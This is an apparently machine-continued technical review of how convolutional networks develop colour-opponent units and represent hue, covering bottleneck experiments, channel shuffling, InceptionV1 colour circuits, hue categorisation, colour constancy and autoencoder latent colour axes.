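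This does not necessarily count against the redundancy account, even though CIELAB has already separated lightness from colour. A unit that simply copies the green–red channel will be excited by one of those colours and inhibited by the other. It does not need to subtract one channel from another, because the opposition is built into the input. Testing the redundancy account would require examining the weights to see whether the units still systematically oppose the new channels to each other.

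### House numbers, scenes and mosaics

Colour-opponent units were less common in networks trained to read digits from the Street View House Numbers dataset, and a narrow bottleneck made them only slightly more common. Spatially opponent units remained abundant in the bottleneck. The largest of these networks were over 90% accurate, so poor learning is unlikely to explain the difference.

The result fits the semantic account, since a red 7 and a blue 7 are the same digit. But the pictures changed along with the task, and photographs of house numbers may contain different colours from photographs of animals and vehicles. A cleaner test would use the same house-number pictures with two sets of labels, one for the digit and one for its colour.

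Harris and colleagues trained the ImageNet networks on images of 128 by 128 pixels and could train only three copies of each combination. Opponency increased only for the narrowest bottlenecks and was generally less common than on CIFAR-10. The networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy, so these results are weak evidence about networks that have learned ImageNet well.

*Anatomically Constrained ResNets Exhibit Opponent Receptive Fields; so What?* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) addressed this problem by placing a bottleneck in front of ResNet-50, a much more capable classifier. *Human Processes in Artificial Vision* (Harris, 2022) describes the experiment in more detail. It used three networks at each of the six bottleneck widths, and all of them had an accuracy within 2% of an ordinary ResNet-50's 76.15%.

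This experiment reversed the main CIFAR-10 result. In most of the networks, about half of the bottleneck units were colour-opponent, but when the bottleneck had only one unit, that unit responded to brightness instead, in some cases more strongly to dark areas than to light ones. Harris calls such units luminance-opponent because they respond more strongly to some shades than to mid-grey and less strongly to others. Any unit whose output steadily rises or falls with brightness meets this definition.

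The redundancy account predicts that a lone unit will encode brightness. In the worked example, brightness carries 94.5% of the variance, so a unit that preserves as much of the picture as possible should encode it. Harris presumes that ImageNet's colours are so varied that a single unit is better used for brightness.

The lone units on CIFAR-10 are then harder to explain, although the zero-tolerance rule may have exaggerated their colour opponency. Nearly all of them were also spatially opponent. A centre-surround filter that is nearly balanced leaves small residual responses, which could make it count as colour-opponent even if it is mostly grey. Measuring how far the responses fall below the baseline would show whether this happened.

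The networks with a single brightness unit still used colour. When Harris generated pictures that they classified with high confidence as particular fruits, the strawberries were red and the lemons were yellow. A brightness unit can carry some information about hue if it weights the three channels unequally. So the usefulness of colour is not enough on its own to make a network develop colour-opponent units.

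The six-category Intel scene collection is another test at 128 by 128 pixels. The best networks trained on it reached about 80% accuracy, and their bottleneck units resembled those trained on CIFAR-10. High resolution therefore does not prevent opponency. But the next two layers hardly differed from each other except at the narrowest bottleneck, so the layer-by-layer arrangement depends partly on the data.

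Harris and colleagues also cut pictures into squares and rearranged the squares into mosaics. As expected, spatial opponency in the bottleneck fell moderately, but colour opponency fell by a similar amount.

Neither account readily predicts the loss of colour opponency. The mosaic contains the same pixels, so the correlations between the channels within each pixel do not change, and the picture's overall colours provide the same clue to its category. The loss suggests that colour opponency depends partly on how colours are arranged, which makes sense if most colour-opponent units are also edge or centre-surround detectors. The sharp colour edges created by the cuts could also have changed the filters.

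### Shuffled channels and random labels

Shuffling the colour channels removes nearly all colour-opponent units but leaves spatially opponent ones. In 2019, Harris and colleagues attributed this to the statistics of natural images. In 2020, they argued instead that networks become colour-opponent because they need to infer colours consistently, and speculated that this helps with classification. The shuffled networks were generally less accurate than those trained on ordinary colour images, and some were less accurate than those trained on greyscale images.

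The loss of colour opponency cannot simply mean that the units had stopped responding to black, which would have left them no room to fall below their baseline. Many units were still spatially opponent, and a spatially opponent unit must respond to black.

Shuffling leaves the channels about as redundant as before but removes the link between hue and category, so the result counts against redundancy alone as an explanation. To see why the link disappears, take a filter whose three weights add up to zero. Across the six possible orders of the channels, each weight meets each of the three colour values twice, so the average response is

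(w_R + w_G + w_B) × (R + G + B) / 3 = 0

A red strawberry raises the response of the red-against-cyan filter in some orders and lowers it equally in others, so on average the response does not help identify the strawberry. In the one-unit learning model, the covariance c_i between the colour and the label is therefore zero, and so is the final weight c_i / λ_i.

Random labels also remove the link between hue and category. Networks trained on them still develop nearly the same overall first-layer profile as networks trained on true labels, which seems to conflict with the earlier result.

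A possible explanation is that hue can help a network memorise individual pictures. Even with random labels, each picture keeps the same hue and label throughout training, so if a picture of a red car is labelled "frog", its redness can help the network remember that label. If the channel order changes each time the picture appears, the network cannot use hue in this way. Harris and colleagues don't specify whether they chose a new order each time or kept one order for each picture.

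The two results also come from different measurements. The random-label studies measured first-layer weights without separating colour from brightness, whereas Harris and colleagues measured responses to hue in later layers. To compare them properly, one could train the same network in six conditions and measure the signs and sizes of its first-layer colour weights:

| Labels | Order of the colour channels | Hue predicts the category | Hue helps identify a training picture |
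|---|---|---|---|
| True | Original | Yes | Yes |
| True | Shuffled once per picture | No | Yes |
| True | Shuffled at every showing | No | No |
| Random | Original | No | Yes |
| Random | Shuffled once per picture | No | Yes |
| Random | Shuffled at every showing | No | No |

If redundancy is enough to produce opponent weights, they should appear in all six conditions. If they require a meaningful link between hue and category, they should appear only in the first. If they form whenever hue helps to reduce the training error, even through memorisation, they should appear in every condition except the two where the order changes at every showing.

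These conditions would not answer the earlier objection that shuffling leaves no single colour axis standing out. One can avoid this problem by instead subtracting the average colour and splitting each pixel into its three principal components. Each time a picture appears, the signs of both colour components are then reversed throughout the picture with probability one half, while brightness is left unchanged.

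Each component keeps its variance and the components remain uncorrelated, so the correlations between the red, green and blue channels match those in the original pictures. But a given object is now equally likely to appear in either of two opposite colours. If opponent filters still formed with the usual axes, that would be strong evidence for the redundancy account. If they disappeared, redundancy with unequal axes would not be enough to produce them either.

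### Whether opponent colours improve robustness

A feature can form without improving performance, but Harris and colleagues suggest that opponent units might help a network generalise because they encode the input more efficiently. As mild support, they note that their most accurate colour networks had a bottleneck of only two units, followed by four cortical layers.

Harris tested whether bottlenecks protect networks against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture meant to cause a wrong answer. In the ResNet-50 networks, narrower bottlenecks slightly reduced accuracy under attack. In the CIFAR-10 networks, narrow bottlenecks made no significant difference to this accuracy, although they had raised the share of colour-opponent units. The CIFAR-10 result is more relevant here because the narrowest ResNet-50 bottlenecks contained no colour-opponent units.

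In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested opponent colours more directly by building them into the input. They trained five networks for segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. The training images were ordinary street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and the test images were street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow from the ACDC dataset.

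The opponent version converts each pixel into three values:

- brightness = (R + G + B) / 3
- red–green = (R − G) / 2
- blue–yellow = (2B − R − G) / 6

It then subtracts the average of five increasingly blurred copies from each channel, which leaves mainly local contrast. The single-colour version applies the same contrast step to red, green and blue separately, so comparing the two isolates the effect of opponent colours. A third version uses only brightness.

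The scores below are averages over three training runs. They measure the overlap between the predicted and the true regions, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Network | Unprocessed RGB | Brightness contrast | Single-colour contrast | Opponent contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 23.59 | 32.80 | 34.63 | 33.74 |
| Mask2Former | 42.05 | 46.83 | 45.23 | 44.93 |
| UPerNet | 25.65 | 28.34 | 28.22 | 29.15 |
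| SegFormer | 41.11 | 38.00 | 38.74 | 38.87 |
| InternImage | 72.02 | 67.93 | 68.44 | 67.66 |

Opponent colours did better than single colours in two networks and worse in three. Every difference was below one point and smaller than the variation between runs of the opponent version. The contrast step had a much larger effect, improving three networks and making the other two worse. Stracke and colleagues report that all their versions helped at night, but this table provides no evidence that opponent colours add any benefit beyond that of contrast.

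A large difference between RGB and opponent inputs is unlikely, because the opponent values are an invertible linear mixture of red, green and blue, and the contrast step treats all three channels identically. A linear first layer can therefore compute the same weighted sums from either version by using different weights. Opponent inputs add no information, though they could still affect how quickly a network learns or how well its pretrained weights suit the new channels.

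## What later layers of classifiers do with colour

A first-layer unit only takes a weighted sum of its inputs before the ReLU, so it can oppose one colour to another but do little else with colour. Later layers combine outputs that have already passed through a ReLU. In trained classifiers, these layers contain units that separate colour from grey, detect outlines wherever the colour changes, or respond to a colour only on a particular shape.

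### From complementary colours to colour against grey

A Google team won the 2014 ImageNet competition with the classifier InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Its first layer, like AlexNet's, consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, but they are messier than those in other networks, possibly because the training signal reached the early layers only weakly. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which make deep networks easier to train.

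The second layer has colour-contrast detectors that tolerate more variation in the pattern. The third adds colour centre-surround units, which respond to one colour in the middle of the receptive field and another around it. Through the third layer, the contrast detectors respond to transitions between nearly complementary colours, such as blue and yellow. From the fourth layer, mixed3a, many colour units instead compare a colour with the absence of colour.

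Arithmetic may partly explain the complementary pairing. Any linear filter that responds to red but ignores grey must respond to cyan with the opposite sign, as the red-against-cyan filter in the first section does. To that extent, we don't need the statistics of photographs or the usefulness of colour to explain the pairing.

After a ReLU, a network can treat cyan and grey differently. The fourth layer contains black-and-white detectors, which respond when colour is absent. Almost all the large weights in their circuit are negative and come from colour units in the layer below, so that such a detector roughly computes

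NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...)

A ReLU unit can do this with a positive bias and a negative weight on each colour unit. As an illustration, take the red and cyan units from the first section and build a blue and a yellow one in the same way, with weights (−0.5, −0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, −1) on red, green and blue. A detector with a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 on each of the four then gives:

| Input | Red unit | Cyan unit | Blue unit | Yellow unit | Detector |
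|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or white | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Green (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pale red (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A detector needs both opposing pairs to tell all colours from grey. The yellowish green (0.5, 1, 0) gives zero in both the red and the cyan unit, so a detector that read only those two could not distinguish it from grey. All four units give zero only if the red, green and blue values are equal.

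This detector depends entirely on colour, but several of the usual tests would miss it. No hue raises its response above the response to black, so it is not colour-opponent by the rule of Harris and colleagues. The patches that excite it most are grey, so their average has no colour and converting them to greyscale changes nothing, which makes both colour-selectivity indices zero. Comparing its responses to colour and grey images does detect it, because its response rises when the colour is removed.

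A later unit can use the black-and-white detector to respond to red beside grey. If it adds the red unit's output on the left to the black-and-white detector's output on the right, with a bias of −1, it gives 1 for red beside grey and 0 for red beside cyan. The first-layer colour-contrast detector responds more strongly to red beside cyan, giving 2, than to red beside grey, giving 1.

Black-and-white detectors may help with classification because some ImageNet categories contain more greyscale photographs than others. One of InceptionV1's later units detects black-and-white portraits.

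The fifth layer, mixed3b, contains boundary detectors, which respond to the transition from one object to another. They combine several cues. The most important may be a change between fine and coarse texture, but a change of colour also excites them, and its direction hardly matters. Two colour-contrast detectors with reversed weights are enough to produce this indifference. If one computes a difference d before the ReLU, the other computes −d, and adding their outputs gives

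max(0, d) + max(0, −d) = |d|

Red beside cyan and cyan beside red both give 2, so the result marks an edge but doesn't indicate which colour is on which side.

Colour can help a classifier find outlines even if objects have no characteristic colours. A detector that uses colour this way would still work on pictures with shuffled colour channels, because shuffling leaves the coloured edges in place. Harris and colleagues found hardly any colour-opponent units after shuffling, which suggests that finding outlines was not enough to produce them in small networks. However, their test misses balanced colour-contrast detectors, which are the units an outline detector needs.

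The grouping of InceptionV1's units into families is also provisional. People sorted its first 1,056 units partly by eye and spent only a few minutes on many of them.

### How much of a network responds to colour

Population studies measure every unit in the same way. One such study, *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, covers VGG-M, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier from 2014. By the angle index, 40% of the units in the first layer were colour-selective, 30% in the second, and about 20% in each of the next three convolutional layers. The number of colour-selective units still rises, from about 38 of 96 in the first layer to about 100 of 512 in each of the three deepest convolutional layers, because the deeper layers have more units.

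Some of the deeper units combine a colour with an object. One in the fourth layer responds most strongly to red mushrooms, and one in the fifth to ladybirds. Rafegas and Vanrell describe a similar progression, in which early units represent coloured edges with a few opposing colours and units beyond the first layer cover more hues. In the deepest layers, colour and shape are closely entangled in units for faces, car wheels or an object surrounded by blue sky.

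Switching to greyscale pictures raised VGG-M's top-1 error rate from 27.50% to 51.12% and its top-5 error rate from 10.14% to 26.37%. The network clearly relied on colour. But it had trained on ordinary photographs, so some of the extra errors may have occurred because grey pictures were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked useful information.

Engilberge and colleagues tested whether colour units respond mainly to particular categories. For each colour-sensitive unit in VGG-19, they summed its responses to the pictures in each category and converted the sums to shares of the unit's total response. Their skewness score is the standard deviation of these shares divided by its maximum possible value. The score is 0 if all categories have equal shares and 1 if a single category accounts for the whole response.

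The pictures that most excited one unit in the last convolutional layer all contained yellow buses, and the unit scored 0.22. At that score, if one of the 20 categories stood out and the other 19 had equal shares, the top category would account for only 26% of the total response. A unit whose top pictures suggest a yellow-bus detector can therefore still respond mostly to other things. A first-layer unit scored 0.13, although its filter covers only 3 by 3 pixels, so some of the skew probably comes from unequal numbers of pictures per category.

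On average, the skewness rose and colour sensitivity fell with depth. Engilberge and colleagues conclude that deeper units are more specific to categories and less sensitive to colour. However, their pictures came from categories such as aeroplanes and sheep, which are hard to identify by colour. Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, suggests that this may be why they found so few colour-sensitive units.

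*Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018) reports a study of AlexNet that was modelled on recordings from nerve cells and used stimuli including coloured discs on a grey background. Higher layers responded less to colour on average than lower ones. However, Flachot reports that the last convolutional layer responded much more strongly to coloured discs than to grey ones. Both findings can hold if the deep units responded weakly to all discs, as he also reports, but less weakly to the coloured ones.

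In the same study, Flachot and his co-author compared the first-layer filters of 35 trained copies of AlexNet with the principal components of the training pixels. The filters fell into two groups of about equal size, one responding mainly to colour and the other to brightness. The colour filters tended to lie along the two chromatic principal components. This fits the redundancy account, though the preference was broad and became visible only when they pooled the 3,360 filters from all 35 copies.

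The division between colour and brightness on AlexNet's two processors was stronger than chance in 32 of the 35 copies. Copies with a sharper division tended to be slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.41), but all the copies were within 0.5% of one another in accuracy, so the division had little practical value.

### Recolouring each unit's favourite picture

Discs are poor stimuli for a unit that responds to dog faces, so Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, gave each unit its own stimulus. For each unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, they searched the 1.2 million training images for the patch that excited it most. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the patch into regions of similar colour, and changed the hue and chroma (the strength of a colour, or its distance from grey) of one region at a time. The pattern of light and dark stayed the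 same, so the unit always received its preferred shape.

By this method, colour sensitivity was high in the last convolutional layer of all three networks. Much of the disagreement about depth comes from the choice of stimulus:

| Networks | Stimuli | Colour in deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | Average of the most exciting patches | Smaller share of colour-selective units |
| VGG-19 | Photographs and their grey copies | Lower average sensitivity |
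| AlexNet | Coloured discs on grey | Lower average response |
| AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 | Each unit's best patch, recoloured | Peak in the last convolutional layer |

A unit that needs both a shape and a colour responds weakly to a disc of any colour. It also responds to few photographs in a mixed collection, so removing their colour hardly changes its average response. The last method suits deep units best, although it measures each unit only on the picture where colour was most likely to affect its response.

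The recoloured patches also showed that double-opponent units were common in AlexNet's first layer but did not become common in the VGG networks until about the fourth. Flachot attributes the difference to receptive field size. Most units with receptive fields less than about 10 pixels across preferred one hue throughout, while many with fields around that size preferred different colours in different places. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide, while VGG networks reach a similar width by stacking layers of 3-by-3 filters.

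Deeper units were more varied. Some preferred up to three hues, each in its own region of the patch. Others responded to two hues in the same region, one more strongly than the other, and the two were usually opposites.

The early layers of each network preferred a wide range of hues. With depth, these preferences gradually narrowed to a single axis between blue and orange. Recordings from macaques show nearly the reverse. Colour cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which comes before the cortex, prefer hues along two axes. Those in the primary visual cortex prefer a wider range of hues, and those in the next cortical area, V2, have no favoured axis.

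The blue–orange axis describes which hues excite the units most, not which inhibit them. A unit that responds to two opposite hues in one region may be excited by both, like the earlier unit that adds red and cyan signals. A late layer could therefore contain many blue–orange units without much blue–orange opponency.

The networks also made more errors when the patches of colour-sensitive units were recoloured. Accuracy was lowest when the hue was about 90 degrees from the original, and it was then lower than for grey versions of the same pictures.

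Rotating hues by 90 degrees does more damage than rotating them by 180, which is odd if orange excites the units and blue inhibits them, since turning orange into blue should then do the most damage. Units excited by both colours would explain the result, because a 180-degree rotation turns orange into blue and leaves the response fairly high, while a 90-degree rotation moves orange off the orange-blue axis. Alternatively, the hues at 90 degrees may be rarer in photographs. Lengyel and colleagues report that convolutional classifiers struggle when the training data represent colour variations unevenly.

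The size of the drop does not generalise to ordinary photographs, because each of these patches was the training-set patch that activated some unit most strongly.

### A colour code that depends on the object

*Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* (Taylor and Xu, 2021) examines whole layers instead of single units. It tests whether a network represents the relations between colours in the same way for every object. The classifiers studied were AlexNet, VGG19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a small network designed to resemble the primate visual system, with feedback connections.

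Taylor and Xu showed each network 50 objects in 12 colours of equal luminance and saturation. For each object, the 12 colours produce 12 patterns of activity in a layer, and the correlations between the 66 pairs of patterns form a profile. The profile shows, for example, whether the layer's response to a red hat is closer to its response to an orange hat or a purple one. They then correlated the profiles of every two objects, which makes 1,225 comparisons per layer. A high correlation means that the similarities and differences between the layer's responses to colours are similar for both objects, such as a hat and a necklace.

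In all five networks, the profiles were very similar in the early layers and diverged in later ones. They also diverged for silhouettes without internal detail, and even for 12 plain bars at different angles, so the divergence doesn't require recognisable objects. It was stronger for the textured objects in most of the networks.

To test whether the divergence comes from natural pairings of colour and object, such as yellow with bananas, Taylor and Xu trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures that were each repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which breaks these pairings. The profiles still diverged, and for textured objects they did so slightly more steeply than after training on the original pictures. In 100 copies each of AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights, the divergence was much smaller. Learning to classify therefore mixes colour with shape even if no object has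 a typical colour.

The strength of the colour signal, measured by how far apart the 12 patterns lay, showed no trend across layers that was common to all the networks. It rose and then dropped at the last layer in AlexNet, fell overall in VGG19, and showed no obvious pattern in the other three. It was always greater in trained networks than in random ones, yet the random networks had the most similar profiles, so a fading colour signal does not explain the divergence.

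A deep unit's hue preference, measured on one shape, may not hold for another. The blue–orange axis combines thousands of preferences, each of which Flachot and Gegenfurtner measured on a different patch.

### Borders between hues

Hue varies continuously, but people divide it into categories such as green and blue. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a classifier does something similar without training on colour names.

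They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, froze its weights and replaced only the output layer. They trained the new layer to sort pictures of the word "color", printed in a vivid hue on mid-grey, into between four and nine classes. Each class covered a narrow band of hues, and the bands together covered 20% of the hue circle. They then tested hues from the whole circle to find where the network's classification changed from one class to the next.

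The key step was to move the training bands and repeat the procedure. The borders between classes should move with the bands if the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, but stay put if it already grouped hues into categories. After 900 training sessions, the borders clustered at about seven places.

The borders between colour categories shifted somewhat. De Vries and colleagues compared these shifts with those in two simulations, a continuous one with movable borders and a categorical one from a network trained directly on the seven categories. The distribution of shifts overlapped by 74% with the categorical simulation and by 48% with the continuous one, but it differed significantly from both, so the network's colour code is better described as partly categorical.

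Another search used an evolutionary algorithm that began with 100 random sets of seven borders, kept the sets that the network could learn fastest, and recombined them over 40 generations. It settled on nearly the same borders in 12 runs, except between green and turquoise. The borders also affected performance on simple coloured drawings. When a new output layer learned 14 kinds of object, each in its own band of hues, it used colour to distinguish objects in different colour categories and shape to distinguish objects in the same category.

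Peer reviewers of the first version objected that it contained no human data and that the network's colour categories might not come from recognising objects. The team then asked ten people, two of them authors, to match each of 35 hues to one of seven coloured discs whose hues shifted from trial to trial. The borders between people's categories also stayed largely in place despite these shifts. As in the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and broadest around green.

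One reviewer asked de Vries and colleagues for a network with random weights and a network trained on pictures whose colours did not help with recognition. In their published reply, they report that the random network gave noisy results but still showed some tendency towards fixed borders between categories. They suggest that the network's structure may make categories more likely. The hue circle could also contribute, since it follows the edges of the RGB cube and turns a corner at each of the six extreme hues. A smoother circle also gave categories, but they were noisier.

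For the second control, they randomly shifted the hues of each picture as it entered the network, and clear borders disappeared. This control has the same ambiguity as the channel shuffling of Harris and colleagues, because it also evens out the distribution of hues.

De Vries and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the ImageNet pictures and changing the labels. They trained another ResNet-18 to tell natural scenes from artificial ones. Its last layer still had some fixed borders, but they did not divide the hue circle into humanlike categories. The training labels therefore influenced how the last layer represented hue. This supports the semantic account better than the random hues do, although a network with only two possible answers may simply have needed less colour information.

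The training pictures also influence the borders. Clustering the pixel colours of ImageNet, without a network or labels, partly reproduced them. De Vries and colleagues report in their reply to the reviewers that the first layer of the object classifier already strongly reflected the categories. They could not tell whether this came from the distribution of colours or from the influence of the labels during training. Testing the first layer of the scene classifier would help to separate these explanations, since it learned from similar pictures with different labels.

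### Naming surface colours under changing light

Recognising an object by its colour requires allowing for the lighting, because a white wall reflects bluish light in shade and reddish light at sunset. Colour constancy is the ability to assign a surface the same colour under different lights. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained networks directly on this task in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*.

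The dataset consisted of 446,400 computer-generated pictures of an object floating in a room. Each object had one of 2,115 shapes and the surface colour of one of the 1,600 chips in the Munsell system, a standard set of colour samples. The lighting used 279 natural spectra, either measured or standard. The network received simulated cone signals instead of RGB values, and its task was to identify the chip.

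A network that ignored the light would have made many errors, because the lights had a standard deviation of 8.55 units of perceived colour difference, while neighbouring chips differ by a median of 7.3. Yet even the simplest network, DeepCC, averaged 0.75 on an index where 0 means no constancy and 1 means perfect constancy, which is around the highest values measured in people. Flachot reports that the other networks came close to 1.

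The networks used the surroundings to estimate the colour of the light. Accuracy fell when the experimenters removed cues from the scene, such as the coloured patches on the back wall, or lit the background differently from the object. Constancy was better for new lights along the range of natural daylight, from yellowish to bluish, than for reddish or greenish ones. This is to be expected, since the training lights came from daylight and forests.

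DeepCC, which has three convolutional layers, arranged the surface colours along lightness, hue and chroma, much as people do. Larger ResNet-based networks named the colours more accurately but arranged them in a more complex way. Therefore, even a task that consists only of naming colours does not determine how a network represents them.

### Why blue and orange

The preference for blue and orange in late layers could reflect the colours of objects, the range of daylight, or the colours most common in photographs.

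Flachot measured hue in coordinates based on the principal components of the training pixels, and the blue–orange axis is one of these components. The example with three correlated channels in the section on natural colour statistics gives a similar result. The colour direction with the most variance was red against blue, which runs from orange, (1, 0.5, 0), through mid-grey to blue, (0, 0.5, 1). This direction had about ten times the variance of green against magenta.

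A large variance does not make an axis informative about objects, however. For that, one needs to compare two quantities:

ratio = (variance of the category averages) / (average variance within a category)

Multiplying all the values along an axis by a constant doesn't change the ratio of between-category to within-category variance. If blue–orange had ten times the variance of green–magenta both between and within categories, the two axes would separate the categories equally well. Blue–orange would indicate object identity better than green–magenta only if its ratio were higher.

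*The "super-importance of hue" in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that objects in several image databases lie overwhelmingly in the orangish part of colour space. De Vries and colleagues cite earlier findings that objects have warmer colours than their backgrounds, and that colour alone can separate animate from inanimate objects about as well as shape can. Because many objects have sky or water behind them, a blue–orange axis could help separate them from their surroundings. But if most objects are orangish, orange is more useful for detecting an object than for identifying it.

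Daylight is a less convincing explanation. It shifts the same object towards blue in the shade and towards orange in low sun, while the label stays the same. This makes the blue–orange axis less reliable for recognition, so training could lead a classifier to ignore it. However, a network may need to measure the colour of the light before it can correct for it, and blue–orange units would suit this. The constancy networks did use the background in this way, but they were not trained to recognise objects.

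The axis's direction most plausibly comes from the colours of the photographs. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* also found that the preferred colours in VGG-M matched the colour biases of ImageNet. Networks trained on other data can prefer other colours. The small networks of Harris and colleagues, most of which learned from CIFAR-10, favoured green and magenta, although the deeper ones had more units excited by blue. The labels probably influence how much hue information remains in the last layers, as the scene classifier suggests.

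One could test between the explanations by recolouring only the objects in the training pictures, for instance by rotating their hues by 90 degrees. If the axis depends on what distinguishes objects, the late units' colour preferences should rotate with the objects' hues. If it depends on the light or the general colours of the scene, the preferences should mostly stay the same.

The classifiers in these studies are old. AlexNet dates from 2012, the VGG networks and InceptionV1 from 2014, and the first ResNets from 2015. The closest newer evidence is also in *The “super-importance of hue”*, which used simple readouts called linear probes to estimate how well several networks distinguish similar colours. The networks included object classifiers and others trained to pair pictures with text. Like people, they were more sensitive to changes of hue than of chroma, which agrees with what Flachot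 and Gegenfurtner found. But the probes measure how finely a network separates colours, not which hues its units prefer, so the evidence for the narrowing towards blue and orange still appears to come only from AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

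## Colour features in networks trained without class labels

If colour-opponent units form because colour helps to name objects, a network that never receives a class label has one reason less to develop them. Random labels, discussed earlier, carry no meaning, but they still reward a network for telling its training pictures apart. Several other objectives use no class labels at all:

| Objective | What the network learns to do | How colour can help |
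|---|---|---|
| Local prediction | Pick out the true features at one position from random alternatives, given the features around it | Neighbouring points usually have similar colours |
| Masked reconstruction | Fill in hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones | Errors in colour count as errors |
| Autoencoding | Rebuild a whole picture from a compressed code | Errors in colour count as errors |
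| Self-distillation | Match the output that a slowly updated copy of the network gives for another view of the same picture | Two views of a picture share many colours |
| Caption matching | Pair each picture with its own caption instead of other captions | Captions mention colours and coloured things |

Colour is useful for all five tasks, but without class labels it no longer has to predict a category chosen by people. Captions keep much of the link between colour and these categories because they name objects.

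### A brightness unit and two colour differences

The clearest case of opponent units without labels is a small network that Schütt and Ma trained by local prediction on 123,404 photographs. At each position i, the network computes a vector of features f_i. The score for two neighbouring positions is roughly

score = p × G(f_i − f_j) + (1 − p)

where G is a bell-shaped function that is highest when the two vectors are equal. The constant 1 − p limits the penalty at the edge of an object, where neighbours often differ. Training raises the scores of true neighbours relative to those of features drawn at random from other positions and pictures.

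The network's first layer has three units, each with a 3 by 3 filter. After training, each filter's weights were almost the same at all nine positions. One unit's weights had a non-zero average, and it measured something like brightness. The other two took balanced differences, such as red minus green and green minus blue. This opposition is in the weights themselves, not an artefact of how they are displayed.

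These units reduce redundancy but do not remove it. With the illustrative correlations used earlier (0.95 between green and each of the others, 0.85 between red and blue), each difference has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. Their covariance is 0.95 − 0.85 − 1 + 0.95 = 0.05, so their correlation is 0.5. This is well below the correlations between the input channels, but principal component analysis would reduce it to zero.

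The training objective itself favours opponent units. Schütt and Ma scale the features to a variance of 1 in every picture before computing the loss, so a faint colour difference counts as much as a strong brightness signal. Once one feature encodes brightness, a second that does the same would also add little to the score. A classification objective has neither incentive. The experiment therefore shows that opponent units can form without labels, but not that correlated inputs would produce them under every objective.

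The number of units also matters. The neat division into one brightness unit and two colour units appeared when everything sent to the later layers had to pass through three units. Schütt and Ma also trained single-layer models with 50 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and these filters did not divide as neatly. The models learned stripes and local averages, and some of the filters weighted red and green much more than blue.

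The three-unit layer was also the best of the paper's models at finding outlines. It had an F-value of 0.74 on a benchmark of contours drawn by people, against 0.69 for raw pixel values. The F-value combines the share of true contours found with the share of detections that are correct. But the layer averages over nine pixels as well as recoding colour, so the gain may come from the smoothing.

Two older studies found coloured filters in larger first layers. In *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019), most units learned without labels were black and white, but a significant minority detected colour. A classifier built on these fixed filters was almost as accurate as one trained end to end. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), an AlexNet grouped pictures by its own outputs and then learned to predict the groups. Most of its first-layer filters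 captured only colour.

The second result shows that training without labels can still involve categories. Colour is an easy way to sort pictures, and once the groups depend on colour, colour predicts the group. Both studies describe the filters as coloured but do not report the signs of their weights, so the results are evidence of colour units but only suggest opponent ones.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder's encoder compresses a picture into a smaller code, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. The code is still a grid, with a few numbers at each position, one from each unit in the encoder's last layer. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, trained autoencoders with different numbers of these units. To find out what information a unit carried, they added a constant to its output at every position and looked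 at the decoded picture.

In both plain and variational autoencoders (VAEs) with three code units, one unit controlled brightness and the other two controlled opponent colour axes. VAEs add random noise to the code during training and penalise codes that deviate from a standard bell curve.

The evidence for opponent coding in this result is the separation of brightness from colour, not the opposite colours. A unit that merely copied the red input channel would oppose nothing, yet raising its output would make the picture redder and lowering it would shift the picture towards cyan. These changes would also make the picture lighter or darker, as would changes to units that copied green and blue. With three such units, none would control brightness alone.

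In a VAE, the separation has a known explanation. The noise is independent for each unit, and earlier theoretical work cited by Santamaria and colleagues found that this aligns the units with the principal components of the data. A plain autoencoder does not have this noise. Its three outputs could be mixed by any invertible matrix, and if the decoder undid the mixing, the reconstructed picture would be the same. The objective therefore does not determine the axes, just as it does not determine the rotation of whitened axes. Santamaria and colleagues point out the puzzle but do not resolve it. Something in the architecture or the learning process presumably favours the observed axes, as it seems to in classifiers.

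They found colour directions in the VAEs of five text-to-image systems as well, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. These VAEs have between 4 and 32 units in the code, and most units change a mixture of colours, so the opponent axes belong to combinations of units. To recover them, Santamaria and colleagues measured how each unit shifted the colours of decoded objects in CIELAB and then decomposed the shifts into perpendicular directions. Since CIELAB already separates lightness from colour, the other two directions have to be opponent once one lies near lightness. The recovered axes are therefore weaker evidence than those of the three-unit autoencoders. (Nor are these VAEs strictly free of labels, because their training includes a perceptual loss, which usually compares pictures through the features of a trained classifier.)

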